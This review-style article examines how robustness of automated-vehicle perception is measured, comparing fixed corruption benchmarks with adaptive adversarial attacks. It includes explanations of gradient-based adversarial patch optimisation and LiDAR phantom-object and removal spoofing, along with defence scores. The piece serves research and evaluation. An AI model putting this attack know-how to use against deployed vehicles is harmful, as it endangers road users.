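# Fixed test suites and adaptive attacks as evidence that vehicle perception is robust

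## What it means to say that vehicle perception is robust

In automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems, the perception system consists of the sensors and the software that turns their data into a description of the road. Perception is robust if that description stays correct when something disturbs the input, such as fog, a failing sensor or a sticker designed to mislead the software.

Testers have two main ways to check whether vehicle perception is robust. They can run a system on a fixed test suite, a set of disturbed inputs that they chose in advance and use unchanged on every system. Or they can use an adaptive attack, in which they study the finished system with all its protections and build inputs specifically against it. A system can do well on the fixed suite and badly against the adaptive attack. Explaining how this can happen requires an exact definition of "robust."

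### What a perception system produces

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the usual design as a chain of modules. Perception interprets the sensor data, planning predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path, and control issues the steering and braking commands. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so a perception error can pass through planning and control and cause a sudden stop or a collision.

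Camera perception software is typically a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers (its weights) come from training on labelled examples. It takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a box around the object, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and a LiDAR detector returns three-dimensional boxes with scores. Radar measures distance and speed and works well in rain and fog, but has a coarser resolution. Many vehicles combine these sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion.

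Some newer designs organise the whole learned system around the driving plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these designs, argues for judging them by whether their plans are safe and reliable. A separate list of detected objects is easier to test than a plan, because a tester can compare each predicted box with the actual position of the car or pedestrian.

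### Corruptions, patches and gradients

A common corruption is a natural or technical disturbance that nobody optimised to cause errors. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives sensor-like noise, motion blur and changes in brightness and contrast as examples for images. The standard corruption sets for LiDAR cover weather, sensor noise and the loss of some laser beams, according to *ATLAS*, a benchmark of deliberate attacks on LiDAR (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026).

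An adversarial patch is a pattern, printed or digital, that an attacker has optimised to make a model err. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, assume that the attacker can set the pixels inside one region to any values but change nothing outside it. They consider this more realistic than small changes to a whole image, since a person with stickers or paint alters an object that fills only part of the picture. In a well-known early case, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) includes in its classification of attacks, researchers misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

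An attacker who can see inside the model finds such a pattern by following the gradient of the loss. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient lists, for every input value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. If the entry for one pixel is +0.3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003. If the entry is −0.3, darkening the pixel by 0.01 does the same. The attacker begins with an arbitrary pattern, computes the gradient, shifts every pixel in the patch a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the weights to lower the loss.

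An attack needs enough optimisation steps for its search to converge. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran each attack on image classifiers until the search converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. A patch on a real object must also keep working as distance, angle and light change, so researchers optimise it over many simulated views at once.

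Attacks on LiDAR need no pattern. Zhang and colleagues simulate two kinds of attack that require no knowledge of the detector. One uses carefully timed laser signals to add the points of a phantom vehicle, and the other uses signals that suppress the returns from a real one.

### Threat models

Any camera fails if the attacker is allowed to cover the lens, so a claim of robustness has to include a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and point out that a claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

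*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to lower overall performance rather than cause a particular error, and who can manipulate the camera data or the radar data but not both at once. It excludes attacks on the fusion software, communication links and LiDAR. A system that withstands this attacker might still fail against one who disturbs two sensors together. Khan and colleagues cite work in which objects built to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously got past the redundancy checks.

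The size limit in a threat model also affects how defences rank, so a defence that leads at one limit can trail at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared published defences for image classifiers while varying how large a change the attacker could make. On one standard image set, when size was measured in one way, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

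NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the system fully, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without access can also optimise an attack on a different model and then try it on the target, which is called a transferred attack. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on traffic signs, describes black-box attacks as closer to real conditions. That is a fair point about likely roadside attackers, but Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Designs leak, and security engineers have long refused to rely on their secrecy. A system that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box attacker with the same capabilities, but the reverse does not hold.

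### Two scores, and what they leave out

Average precision (AP) is the usual score for a detector. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the real object's box enough. Overlap is the area (or volume) the two boxes share divided by the total they cover. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) sets the threshold at 50%. A detector that accepts less confident detections finds more of the real objects but also reports more false ones, and AP summarises this trade-off in one number. The mean of AP over object classes is mAP. In *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, a black-box attack lowered the mAP of the SECOND detector from 70.43 to 52.51, a loss of about a quarter.

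Attack success rate is the share of attempts that have the intended effect. Zhang and colleagues count a phantom vehicle as a success if any predicted box overlaps it by at least 70%, and a removal as a success if no predicted box overlaps the real vehicle by that much:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{successfully spoofed targets}}{\text{all spoofed targets}}$$

Under this threshold, a removal attack counts as successful even if the detector still reports the car with a box that overlaps it by 65%, though a planner might still brake for that box. AP can instead hide dangerous failures, because it pools the detections of a whole test set. A drop of a quarter in AP could come from many distant parked cars or from the pedestrians directly ahead.

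### The claim and its formula

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct output, $f$ the defended system (the perception model together with every protection added to it) and $A$ the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Write $a(x)$ for the input after attack $a$. The system is robust on $x$ if

$$f(a(x)) = y \quad \text{for every } a \in A .$$

The set $A$ normally includes the option of changing nothing, so the system must also be right on the undisturbed input. Over a test set of $N$ inputs, worst-case accuracy is the share on which the claim holds:

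$$\text{worst-case accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum over $A$ is 0 if any allowed attack succeeds, so the sum counts the inputs on which none does. Chiang and colleagues use this formula for patches, where each attack is a pattern and a place to put it. A detector returns a list of objects, so the tester has to replace "the output is right" with a yes-or-no requirement, such as that the system reports the pedestrian ahead with sufficient overlap.

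The result depends heavily on $A$. Zhang and colleagues tested nine LiDAR detectors and found that those with better scores on undisturbed data tended to withstand point removal better and point injection worse. They traced the weakness against injection to the common practice of pasting recorded objects into other scenes during training. Calling one of these detectors more robust than another therefore means little unless the attack is specified.

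Using the minimum also separates this measure from the usual way of testing against chance disturbances. For noise or rain, a tester can average the results of a few thousand random cases, but this misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. An attacker can search for the failure instead of relying on random trials.

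### Why testing gives an upper bound

Nobody can try every attack in a realistic set. A colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 values with 256 possible levels each, which makes more than $10^{180}$ patterns, and there are 784 places to put it in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Testers therefore try a finite selection $S$ from $A$. Since every attack in $S$ is also in $A$, the minimum over $A$ cannot be higher than the minimum over $S$, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst case. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025), a paper on reducing the computation needed for attack searches, explains that better attacks lower this bound.

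Suppose a system classifies ten images correctly and a tester then tries three attacks, each of which fools the system on a different pair of images. In the table, 1 marks a correct output and 0 marks an error.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Attack B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
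| Attack C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Worst case per image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

If three attacks each fool the system on a different 20% of images, an attacker who picks the right attack for each image reduces accuracy to 40%. A report that lists the attacks separately shows 80% three times, and a reader would easily take 80% for the system's robustness. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to report the per-input figure, here 40%, and Scionis and colleagues likewise keep the best attack for each sample in their evaluation.

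The per-image figure assumes that the attacker can choose a new attack for each image. Someone who must print one pattern and leave it in place cannot do this. If A, B and C were three such patterns, the best choice would still leave 80%. The threat model has to specify which case applies.

Even 40% is only an upper bound. A fourth attack that fools images 7 and 8 would cut it to 20%. To bound the figure from the other side, one needs a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attack within the threat model changes the output on a given input. Certification methods can do this without trying the attacks singly, for instance by calculating the range of values that each layer of the network could reach. Such calculations tend to be cautious and leave some inputs unproven that are in fact safe, so the certified share is a lower bound:

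$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under the attacks tried}$$

If a certificate covers images 9 and 10 in the example, the true value lies between 20% and 40%, and images 7 and 8 remain undecided. Both bounds apply only to these ten images, but a vehicle in use will process different ones. Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about particular inputs gives no guarantee for any others.

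### Two readings of a pass

When a system passes an attack test, either it resists the attacks that the threat model allows, or the test used the wrong attacks for this system. Scionis and colleagues note that a standard battery of attacks cannot distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. The tester may have stopped the search too early, optimised the patch on another model, or followed a gradient that the defence had made useless. This last problem, called gradient masking, makes successful attacks harder to find without eliminating them.

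One successful attack within the threat model refutes the claim of robustness, but no number of unsuccessful attacks proves it, because the claim covers every attack the threat model allows. Athalye and colleagues make the same point about defenders, who have to show that no attack can succeed. An attack from outside the threat model may show that the claim was too narrow to be of practical use, but it does not make the claim false.

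A pass is still some evidence of robustness, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to find a weakness if one existed. Suppose a tester initially thinks a system is equally likely to be robust or to have a hidden weakness. If an attack that would expose nine in ten such weaknesses fails, the probability that the system is robust rises from 50% to about 91%. If the attack would have exposed only one in ten, that probability rises to about 53%. Repeating the weak attack with minor variations adds little evidence, since the variants will probably miss for the same reason.

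Starting at 50% is generous because, according to NIST, there is a history of published defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work.

The asymmetry can also mislead sceptics. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that because no observation can establish that a system is secure, none can refute the claim that it is insecure without some favoured protection. Demands for protection therefore accumulate, and none is ever removed. By the same logic, no test could correct an assessor who answers every pass with "a better attack may exist". Herley accepted that stated goals avoid part of the difficulty, since anyone can observe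 whether a system meets them. But those goals may not cover what real attackers will do, and a single attack outside them can show this.

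## Test sets of weather, blur and sensor noise

Corruption sets are fixed test suites of common corruptions. Their designers start from recordings in which people have already labeled the cars, pedestrians and other objects, and use software to add fog, blur or sensor faults. The objects stay where they were, so the old labels remain valid. According to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024), this method is popular because recording enough real bad weather for a large data set is too expensive.

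### How designers build the sets

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Robust Detection Benchmark, which covers two collections of everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC and COCO) and one of street scenes (Cityscapes). It reuses 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a test set for image classifiers, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the benchmark tests a detector on 75 altered versions of every image.

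In 2023 Dong and colleagues extended the idea to vehicles that carry both cameras and LiDAR. They applied 27 corruptions, again at five severities, to three driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Besides weather, these sets include missing LiDAR points, motion errors, deformed objects and misaligned sensors. According to *RoboFusion* (2024), a paper on a detector tested on two of these sets, Dong and colleagues corrupted only the validation data and left the training data clean.

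Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, built a test set for detectors that merge several camera images into one view from above. It has eight camera corruptions, including failed cameras and missing frames, at three severities. The set shares the name nuScenes-C with another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used. They chose severities that would not destroy performance entirely, which excludes the most extreme conditions.

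*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines several of its ten corruptions in physical units. Fog cuts visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, snow falls at 5, 35 or 70 millimetres per hour, and the LiDAR drops from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4. An assessor can compare the fog and snow figures with the weather in which a manufacturer allows its system to drive.

### Averages and baselines

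Michaelis and colleagues summarise a detector's results as the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and divide it by the score on clean images to get the relative performance (rPC):

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{AP}_{c,s}\qquad\qquad \text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $c$ is the corruption and $s$ the severity. In 2019 the widely used detector Faster R-CNN scored an AP of 36.4 on clean street scenes and an mPC of 12.2, about a third of its clean score. On COCO it kept half.

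KITTI-C uses the same kind of average. Song and colleagues warn that its results are not comparable between camera and LiDAR detectors, because testers leave out camera noise for systems without cameras, so the averages cover different corruptions.

Xie and colleagues measure each detector against a baseline, an older camera detector called DETR3D. They use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation and speed, and runs from 0 to 1. For corruption $i$, the corruption error is

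$$\text{CE}_i=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{3}\left(1-\text{NDS}_{i,s}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{3}\left(1-\text{NDS}^{\text{baseline}}_{i,s}\right)}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over all corruptions. A value below 1 means fewer errors than the baseline. They also report a resilience rate, the share of its own clean score that a detector keeps. The two measures can disagree, as a small case with two of their eight corruptions shows. The scores under corruption are averages over the three severities.

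| Detector | Clean | Bright light | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (baseline) | 0.4224 | 0.4002 | 0.1913 |
| BEVFormer | 0.5174 | 0.4184 | 0.1857 |

$$\text{CE}_{\text{bright}}=\frac{1-0.4184}{1-0.4002}=0.970\qquad \text{CE}_{\text{snow}}=\frac{1-0.1857}{1-0.1913}=1.007\qquad \text{mCE}=0.988$$

By this measure BEVFormer is slightly better than the baseline, but it keeps less of its clean score than DETR3D does. BEVFormer keeps 81% in bright light and 36% in snow, an average of 58%, while DETR3D keeps 95% and 45%, an average of 70%. BEVFormer's clean score is well above DETR3D's, but it loses this entire lead in snow. Results are similar across all eight corruptions, where BEVFormer has an mCE of 98% and a resilience rate of 60%, compared with 71% for DETR3D.

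### What recent detectors score

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the largest comparison, of 61 detectors on COCO. The detectors scored reasonably well on most corruptions, though well below their scores on clean images. They failed almost completely on a few corruptions from a newer collection that simulates fog and camera movement in three dimensions. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) covers newer detectors, YOLOv9 to YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, and each detector's mAP fell steadily as severity rose.

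Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested RoboDistill, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR, in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. The table compares its mAP on the 27-corruption version of nuScenes-C, averaged over severities, with that of CenterPoint, an older detector that uses only LiDAR.

| Corruption | RoboDistill | CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 59.3 |
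| Snow | 69.0 | 55.9 |
| Fog | 68.0 | 43.8 |
| Gaussian noise on LiDAR points | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| Moving objects | 58.9 | 44.3 |
| Faulty motion compensation | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| Lost field of view | 47.3 | 20.8 |

Errors in motion compensation, which corrects LiDAR data for the car's own movement, reduced RoboDistill's mAP by about a third. Losing part of the LiDAR's view had a similar effect, while snow reduced mAP by about 2%. The motion compensation figures may be wrong, because the paper prints identical ones for KITTI-C, probably due to a copying error in one of the two places.

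The five fusion detectors that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested in 2024 showed a similar pattern, keeping 94% to 99% of their NDS in overexposed images but only 63% to 79% when the LiDAR lost beams. Fog lowered their scores more than it did in RoboDistill's results, and the weakest detector kept 58% of its NDS.

Adding cameras to LiDAR can make a detector worse when the images are degraded. When Xie and colleagues gave BEVFusion, another camera and LiDAR detector, darkened images and intact LiDAR data, its NDS fell from 0.714 to 0.679. A version without cameras scored 0.693.

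Test sets of weather, blur and sensor noise mostly apply one disturbance at a time. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues tested five camera detectors on stop signs in a driving simulator and checked the results qualitatively with recordings from a real vehicle. Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most, and performance dropped further when bad weather coincided with a partly hidden sign.

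They also related the test to stopping distance. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. In wet conditions, the detector therefore has to recognise the sign from about twice as far away, when the sign is also harder to see. An AP averaged over all objects and distances does not show whether the detector can do this.

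### From a pass to a failure rate

Suppose a tester draws 300 situations independently and at random from the conditions a car will meet, and the system handles all of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p=1\%$ that is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049 .$$

A system that fails in 1% of situations or more would therefore pass such a test less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ draws without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million situations takes about three million draws without a failure. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the system works.

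Estimating a failure rate from test results requires random, independent draws, and corruption sets do not provide them. Four photographs in all 75 versions of the Robust Detection Benchmark yield 300 results but show only four scenes. The averages also give every corruption the same weight, however often it occurs on the road. A system that fails in 0.1% of clear situations and 10% of snowy ones fails in 0.2% of situations overall where snow makes up 1% of driving, and in 2.1% where snow makes up 20%. An assessor could reweight the results for a particular region, but only if the simulated severities correspond to real ones. Song and colleagues point out in the RoboDistill paper that the five levels of KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are not directly calibrated in units such as snowfall or visibility.

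It is also uncertain how well results in simulated weather predict results in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors that did better on their simulated corruptions also did better in real rain, snow and darkness, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports a similar link for image classifiers. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, cite a study that reached the opposite conclusion, and suggest that the link holds only where the simulated disturbance looks like the real one.

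Xie and colleagues checked their simulations by adding them to the training data of a detector otherwise trained only on daytime scenes. The detector's NDS on real night scenes rose from 0.085 to 0.125, still far below the 0.387 it scored by day.

A corruption score is useful for comparing detectors and finding particular weaknesses. A very low score in simulated fog is a good reason to keep a system out of fog, but a high score is weaker evidence that the system can handle real fog.

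### Why the inference fails for an attacker

Even a random sample of real driving would not support such a limit on an attacker's success. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the tester draws inputs, and $F$ the set of inputs on which the system fails. A test with 300 successes supports $D(F)<1\%$, so inputs from $F$ are rare in ordinary driving. But an attacker can choose a different distribution $Q$ that contains only inputs from $F$, which makes $Q(F)=100\%$ without changing $D(F)$.

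The limit carries over only if the two distributions are similar. If no set of inputs is more than $k$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$, then

$$Q(F)\le k\cdot D(F).$$

Moving to a region where no weather or other condition is more than three times as common as before raises the limit from 1% to 3%. For an optimised pattern, $k$ is extremely large because ordinary traffic almost never produces that pattern by chance.

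Testing random patterns does not rule out a successful attack. If one in a million of the possible patterns on a colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels fooled the system, a test of 300 random patterns would have a 99.97% chance of finding no failure. An attacker could still search for any of the more than $10^{174}$ patterns that would work.

### Training on the test's own corruptions

A high corruption score also means less if the developers trained the system on the test's corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues forbid training on their 15 corruptions and reserve four others for tuning. Xie and colleagues measured the effect of breaking such a rule by training five detectors on their own test's corruptions and comparing them with the ordinary versions. BEVFormer's NDS in simulated snow doubled from 0.186 to 0.381 and its mean resilience rate rose from 60% to 74%, while its NDS on clean data stayed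 at 0.517. The extra training hardly helped when cameras failed (0.315 against 0.327). They advise against such training for anyone using their set to test a model's design.

Mintun and colleagues asked whether it is enough to leave the exact test corruptions out of training. They trained classifiers on small images with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations, such as shifts and colour changes, and measured the distance between these alterations and each test corruption in the internal features of a neural network. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate exceeded 0.6, so classifiers tended to do better on corruptions that resembled their training alterations. For example, overlaid shifted copies of an image look much like motion blur.

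They then built a new test set from the ten corruptions, out of 30 new ones, that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained classifier had about the same error rate on both sets, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one. All seven special training methods they tried had higher error rates on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square regions of training images, had an error rate of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new set, so its lead over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1.

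The best method, a combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, also lost 7.3 points but still beat ordinary training by 9.4, so part of its improvement was general. Five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more training data, showed no consistent loss, which suggests that the new set was not simply harder. These results are for classifiers, and the effect may differ in size for driving detectors. The results also cast doubt on reserved corruptions as a safeguard. Mintun and colleagues consider the reserved corruptions in ImageNet-C too similar to its test corruptions to show whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

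RoboDistill achieved its high weather scores after Song and colleagues prepared its image component on driving pictures to which they had applied all the benchmark's corruption types. Its AP for cars on KITTI-C rose from 58.0 to 85.5 in snow and from 56.8 to 86.8 in rain. The preparation added driving pictures as well as corruptions, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Song and colleagues also tested whether preparation on one type of noise carries over to others, but they measured only how well the image component reconstructed clean pictures and gave no detection scores for corruptions left out of the preparation.

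### Corruption scores and resistance to attacks

The DetecBench part of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found no correlation across its detectors between robustness to corruption and robustness to attack, which suggests that a corruption score cannot replace attack tests. It measured corruption robustness as the lowest AP under any corruption at the third severity level, and attack robustness as the AP under standard gradient attacks that change the whole image slightly, with 20 optimisation steps. Clean AP correlated strongly with AP under corruption but not with AP under attack, so choosing a more accurate detector tended to improve the corruption score without making the system harder to attack.

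The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the number of detectors suggests. As the study acknowledges, nearly all the detectors scored so low on their worst corruption that there was little variation to correlate. The study also used general-purpose attacks so that it could test every detector with the same ones, and these may have missed weaknesses specific to object detection.

The same study tested 76 models for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. When the attack could change every colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels, almost all the models failed completely, so they could not be compared. When the limit applied to the total size of the change instead, models that withstood corruption better also tended to resist attacks somewhat better. There may be a modest connection, but an assessor could not rely on it.

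A classifier that resists attacks does not necessarily score well on corrupted images either. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports that most methods for making classifiers resist small, bounded attacks do poorly on ImageNet-C and its small-image counterpart. Mintun and colleagues observe that training for robustness to corruption often slightly improves accuracy on ordinary images, whereas training against attacks tends to reduce it.

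## Fixed collections of adversarial patches

A patch collection is a fixed test suite of deliberate attacks. Researchers optimise adversarial patches, place them in photographs and save the resulting images. Unlike fog or blur, each patch targets a particular detector, so a score depends on how closely the tested system resembles that detector.

### How a patch gets into a collection

Designers optimise each patch over many photographs and simulated views at once. Let $x$ be a photograph, $t$ a random change such as a rotation or a different size, and $A(x,p,t)$ the photograph with patch $p$ inserted under that change. To hide people from a detector $f$, the designers look for

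$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(f(A(x,p,t))\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(p).$$

Here $L$ is usually the detector's confidence that a person is present, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and changes. TV (total variation) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search favours smooth patches.

Suppose a patch leaves the detector with a confidence of 0.9 in one photograph and 0.2 in another, an average of 0.55. A small change to the patch that shifts these to 0.5 and 0.4 lowers the average to 0.45, so the search accepts it, even though the patch now works less well in the second photograph. A patch that has to work across many photographs is therefore usually weaker in any one of them than a patch made for that photograph alone.

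In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) used an objective of this kind to make detectors report objects that were not there. They optimised 60 patches, one for each combination of three detectors, ten kinds of object and two shapes. They printed the patches about 25 cm wide on matte card, and 20 volunteers photographed them with their phones, indoors and outdoors.

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the GAP collection from 25 patches from earlier research. Fifteen of them look like natural images, such as a picture of a dog. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection, APDE, in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, and optimised their patches with the formula above.

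| | APRICOT | GAP | APDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 60 | 25 | 94 |
| Images | 1,011 | 9,266 | 94,000 |
| Images per patch | about 17 | about 370 | 1,000 |
| Patch in the image | printed and photographed | inserted by software | inserted by software |
| Usual effect | false objects | hidden people | hidden people |

APDE's 94,000 images are much less varied than their number suggests. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the designers took 1,000 photographs of people from two public test sets and reused them for nearly every patch. Of the 94 patches, 88 come from running eight attack methods on each of 11 detectors, and three of the eight are variants of one method, T-SEA.

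The photographs are also a poor match for images from driving cameras. They show pedestrians in everyday scenes, scaled to 416 by 416 pixels, with a patch on every labelled person. Driving cameras typically record images 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide in which most pedestrians are small.

### Collections for signs and streets

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) criticised APRICOT because the size and position of its patches cannot be changed. Their own benchmark fixes the scenes but lets users supply any patch. They labelled 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. To simulate a patch on each sign, they recorded four reference points for the viewing angle and two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that turn a patch $P$ into $\alpha P+\beta$ to match the photograph's contrast and brightness. To check the method, they photographed 44 real signs with and without a printed patch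 and compared the real patches with the simulated ones.

A tester using REAP optimises a new patch for each detector and type of sign, with five example images, and then measures it on the other signs. Against three ordinary detectors, a patch 25 cm square raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points. Two patches of 25 by 50 cm raised that share to between 50% and 73%.

Hingun and colleagues also tested a cruder method that was common in earlier work, pasting one artificial sign into various backgrounds. On a simplified version of REAP with 11 groups of signs, the small patch succeeded against Faster R-CNN on 39% of the real signs but on 73% of the artificial ones. Lighting explained more of the difference than viewing angle did. A collection of pasted patches may therefore make an undefended detector look worse than it would be on the road.

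Simulated streets offer more control. The CARLA-GeAR tool uses the driving simulator CARLA to produce photorealistic test images with patches, according to *Car-STAGE* (2025), a paper on generating simulated driving data. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) tested a defence on one CARLA-GeAR scene, with patches on roadside billboards. Hingun and colleagues objected that simulated scenes in general are less realistic than photographs and that a varied set takes a lot of work to build.

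Most collections also leave out ordinary disturbances. *The Unseen Adversaries*, a paper on patch defences, presents what it describes as the first dataset to combine patches with natural noise.

### How defences scored on APDE

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences, 11 detectors and 13 attack methods. Nine of the defences are designed to find the patch and cover or repair that part of the image. The other two have mathematical guarantees, and the researchers tested them only in a smaller comparison. The table gives the AP for people when the patches are meant to hide them. The lowest score is the worst result across all pairings of a detector and an attack.

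| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |
| No defence | 30.74 | |

Without patches, the detectors averaged 92.70 AP, so even the best defence restored only about three quarters of the lost AP. The top three defences differ by 0.6 points in their mean scores but by almost 15 in their lowest. Since an attacker can choose the patch that works best, the lowest score is a better guide to security than the mean. Zmask's 6.43 comes from the DDETR detector, which averaged 4.56 with no defence.

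PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving, while NutNet took less than a tenth of a second. But NutNet lowered the AP on images without patches from 92.70 to 89.41, a drop that the table does not show.

The defences helped less against natural-looking patches. On patches from GNAP, a method that produces pictures such as dogs, SAC lowered AP by 0.01 points and NutNet raised it by 7. On ordinary T-SEA patches, SAC raised AP by 12 points and NutNet by 31. But the natural-looking patches were weaker attacks. Without a defence, AP was 73 with GNAP patches and 37 with T-SEA patches. With NutNet, AP was still higher with GNAP patches, at 81 compared with 68 for T-SEA, so the final AP can be fairly high even when a defence adds little.

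Wu and colleagues had suggested that natural-looking patches escape notice because their fine detail resembles their surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and ordinary-looking patches. Using a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, they found that most ordinary-looking patches resembled each other, while the natural-looking ones differed from them. One exception supports their explanation that defences miss unfamiliar patches. The ordinary-looking patches that a method called TC-EGA made for the detector YOLOv2 also differed from the rest, and they too got past NAPGuard and Adyolo.

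Defences that locate patches about equally well can differ in how well they restore detection. Against T-SEA patches, the areas marked by SAC and PAD had overlaps of 21% and 24% with the real patch, but the AP was 49 with SAC and 74 with PAD. Covering part of a patch can disable it, but covering too much can also hide the person. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and did worse than several defences that it had beaten on the stored images.

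GAP's scores measure only whether software finds the patch, so a developer who picks a defence by its GAP score could pick the wrong one. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but the fewest attacks succeeded against NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

### White-box for the detector only

Zheng and colleagues call their collection white-box and describe it as a worst case, because they optimised the patches with full knowledge of the detectors. They did not use any knowledge of the defences. If $D$ is a defence that cleans the image before it reaches the detector, the stored patches and an attack on the defended system have different objectives:

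$$\text{stored patch:}\ \min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(A(x,p,t)))\big]\qquad\quad \text{attack on the defended system:}\ \min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(D(A(x,p,t))))\big]$$

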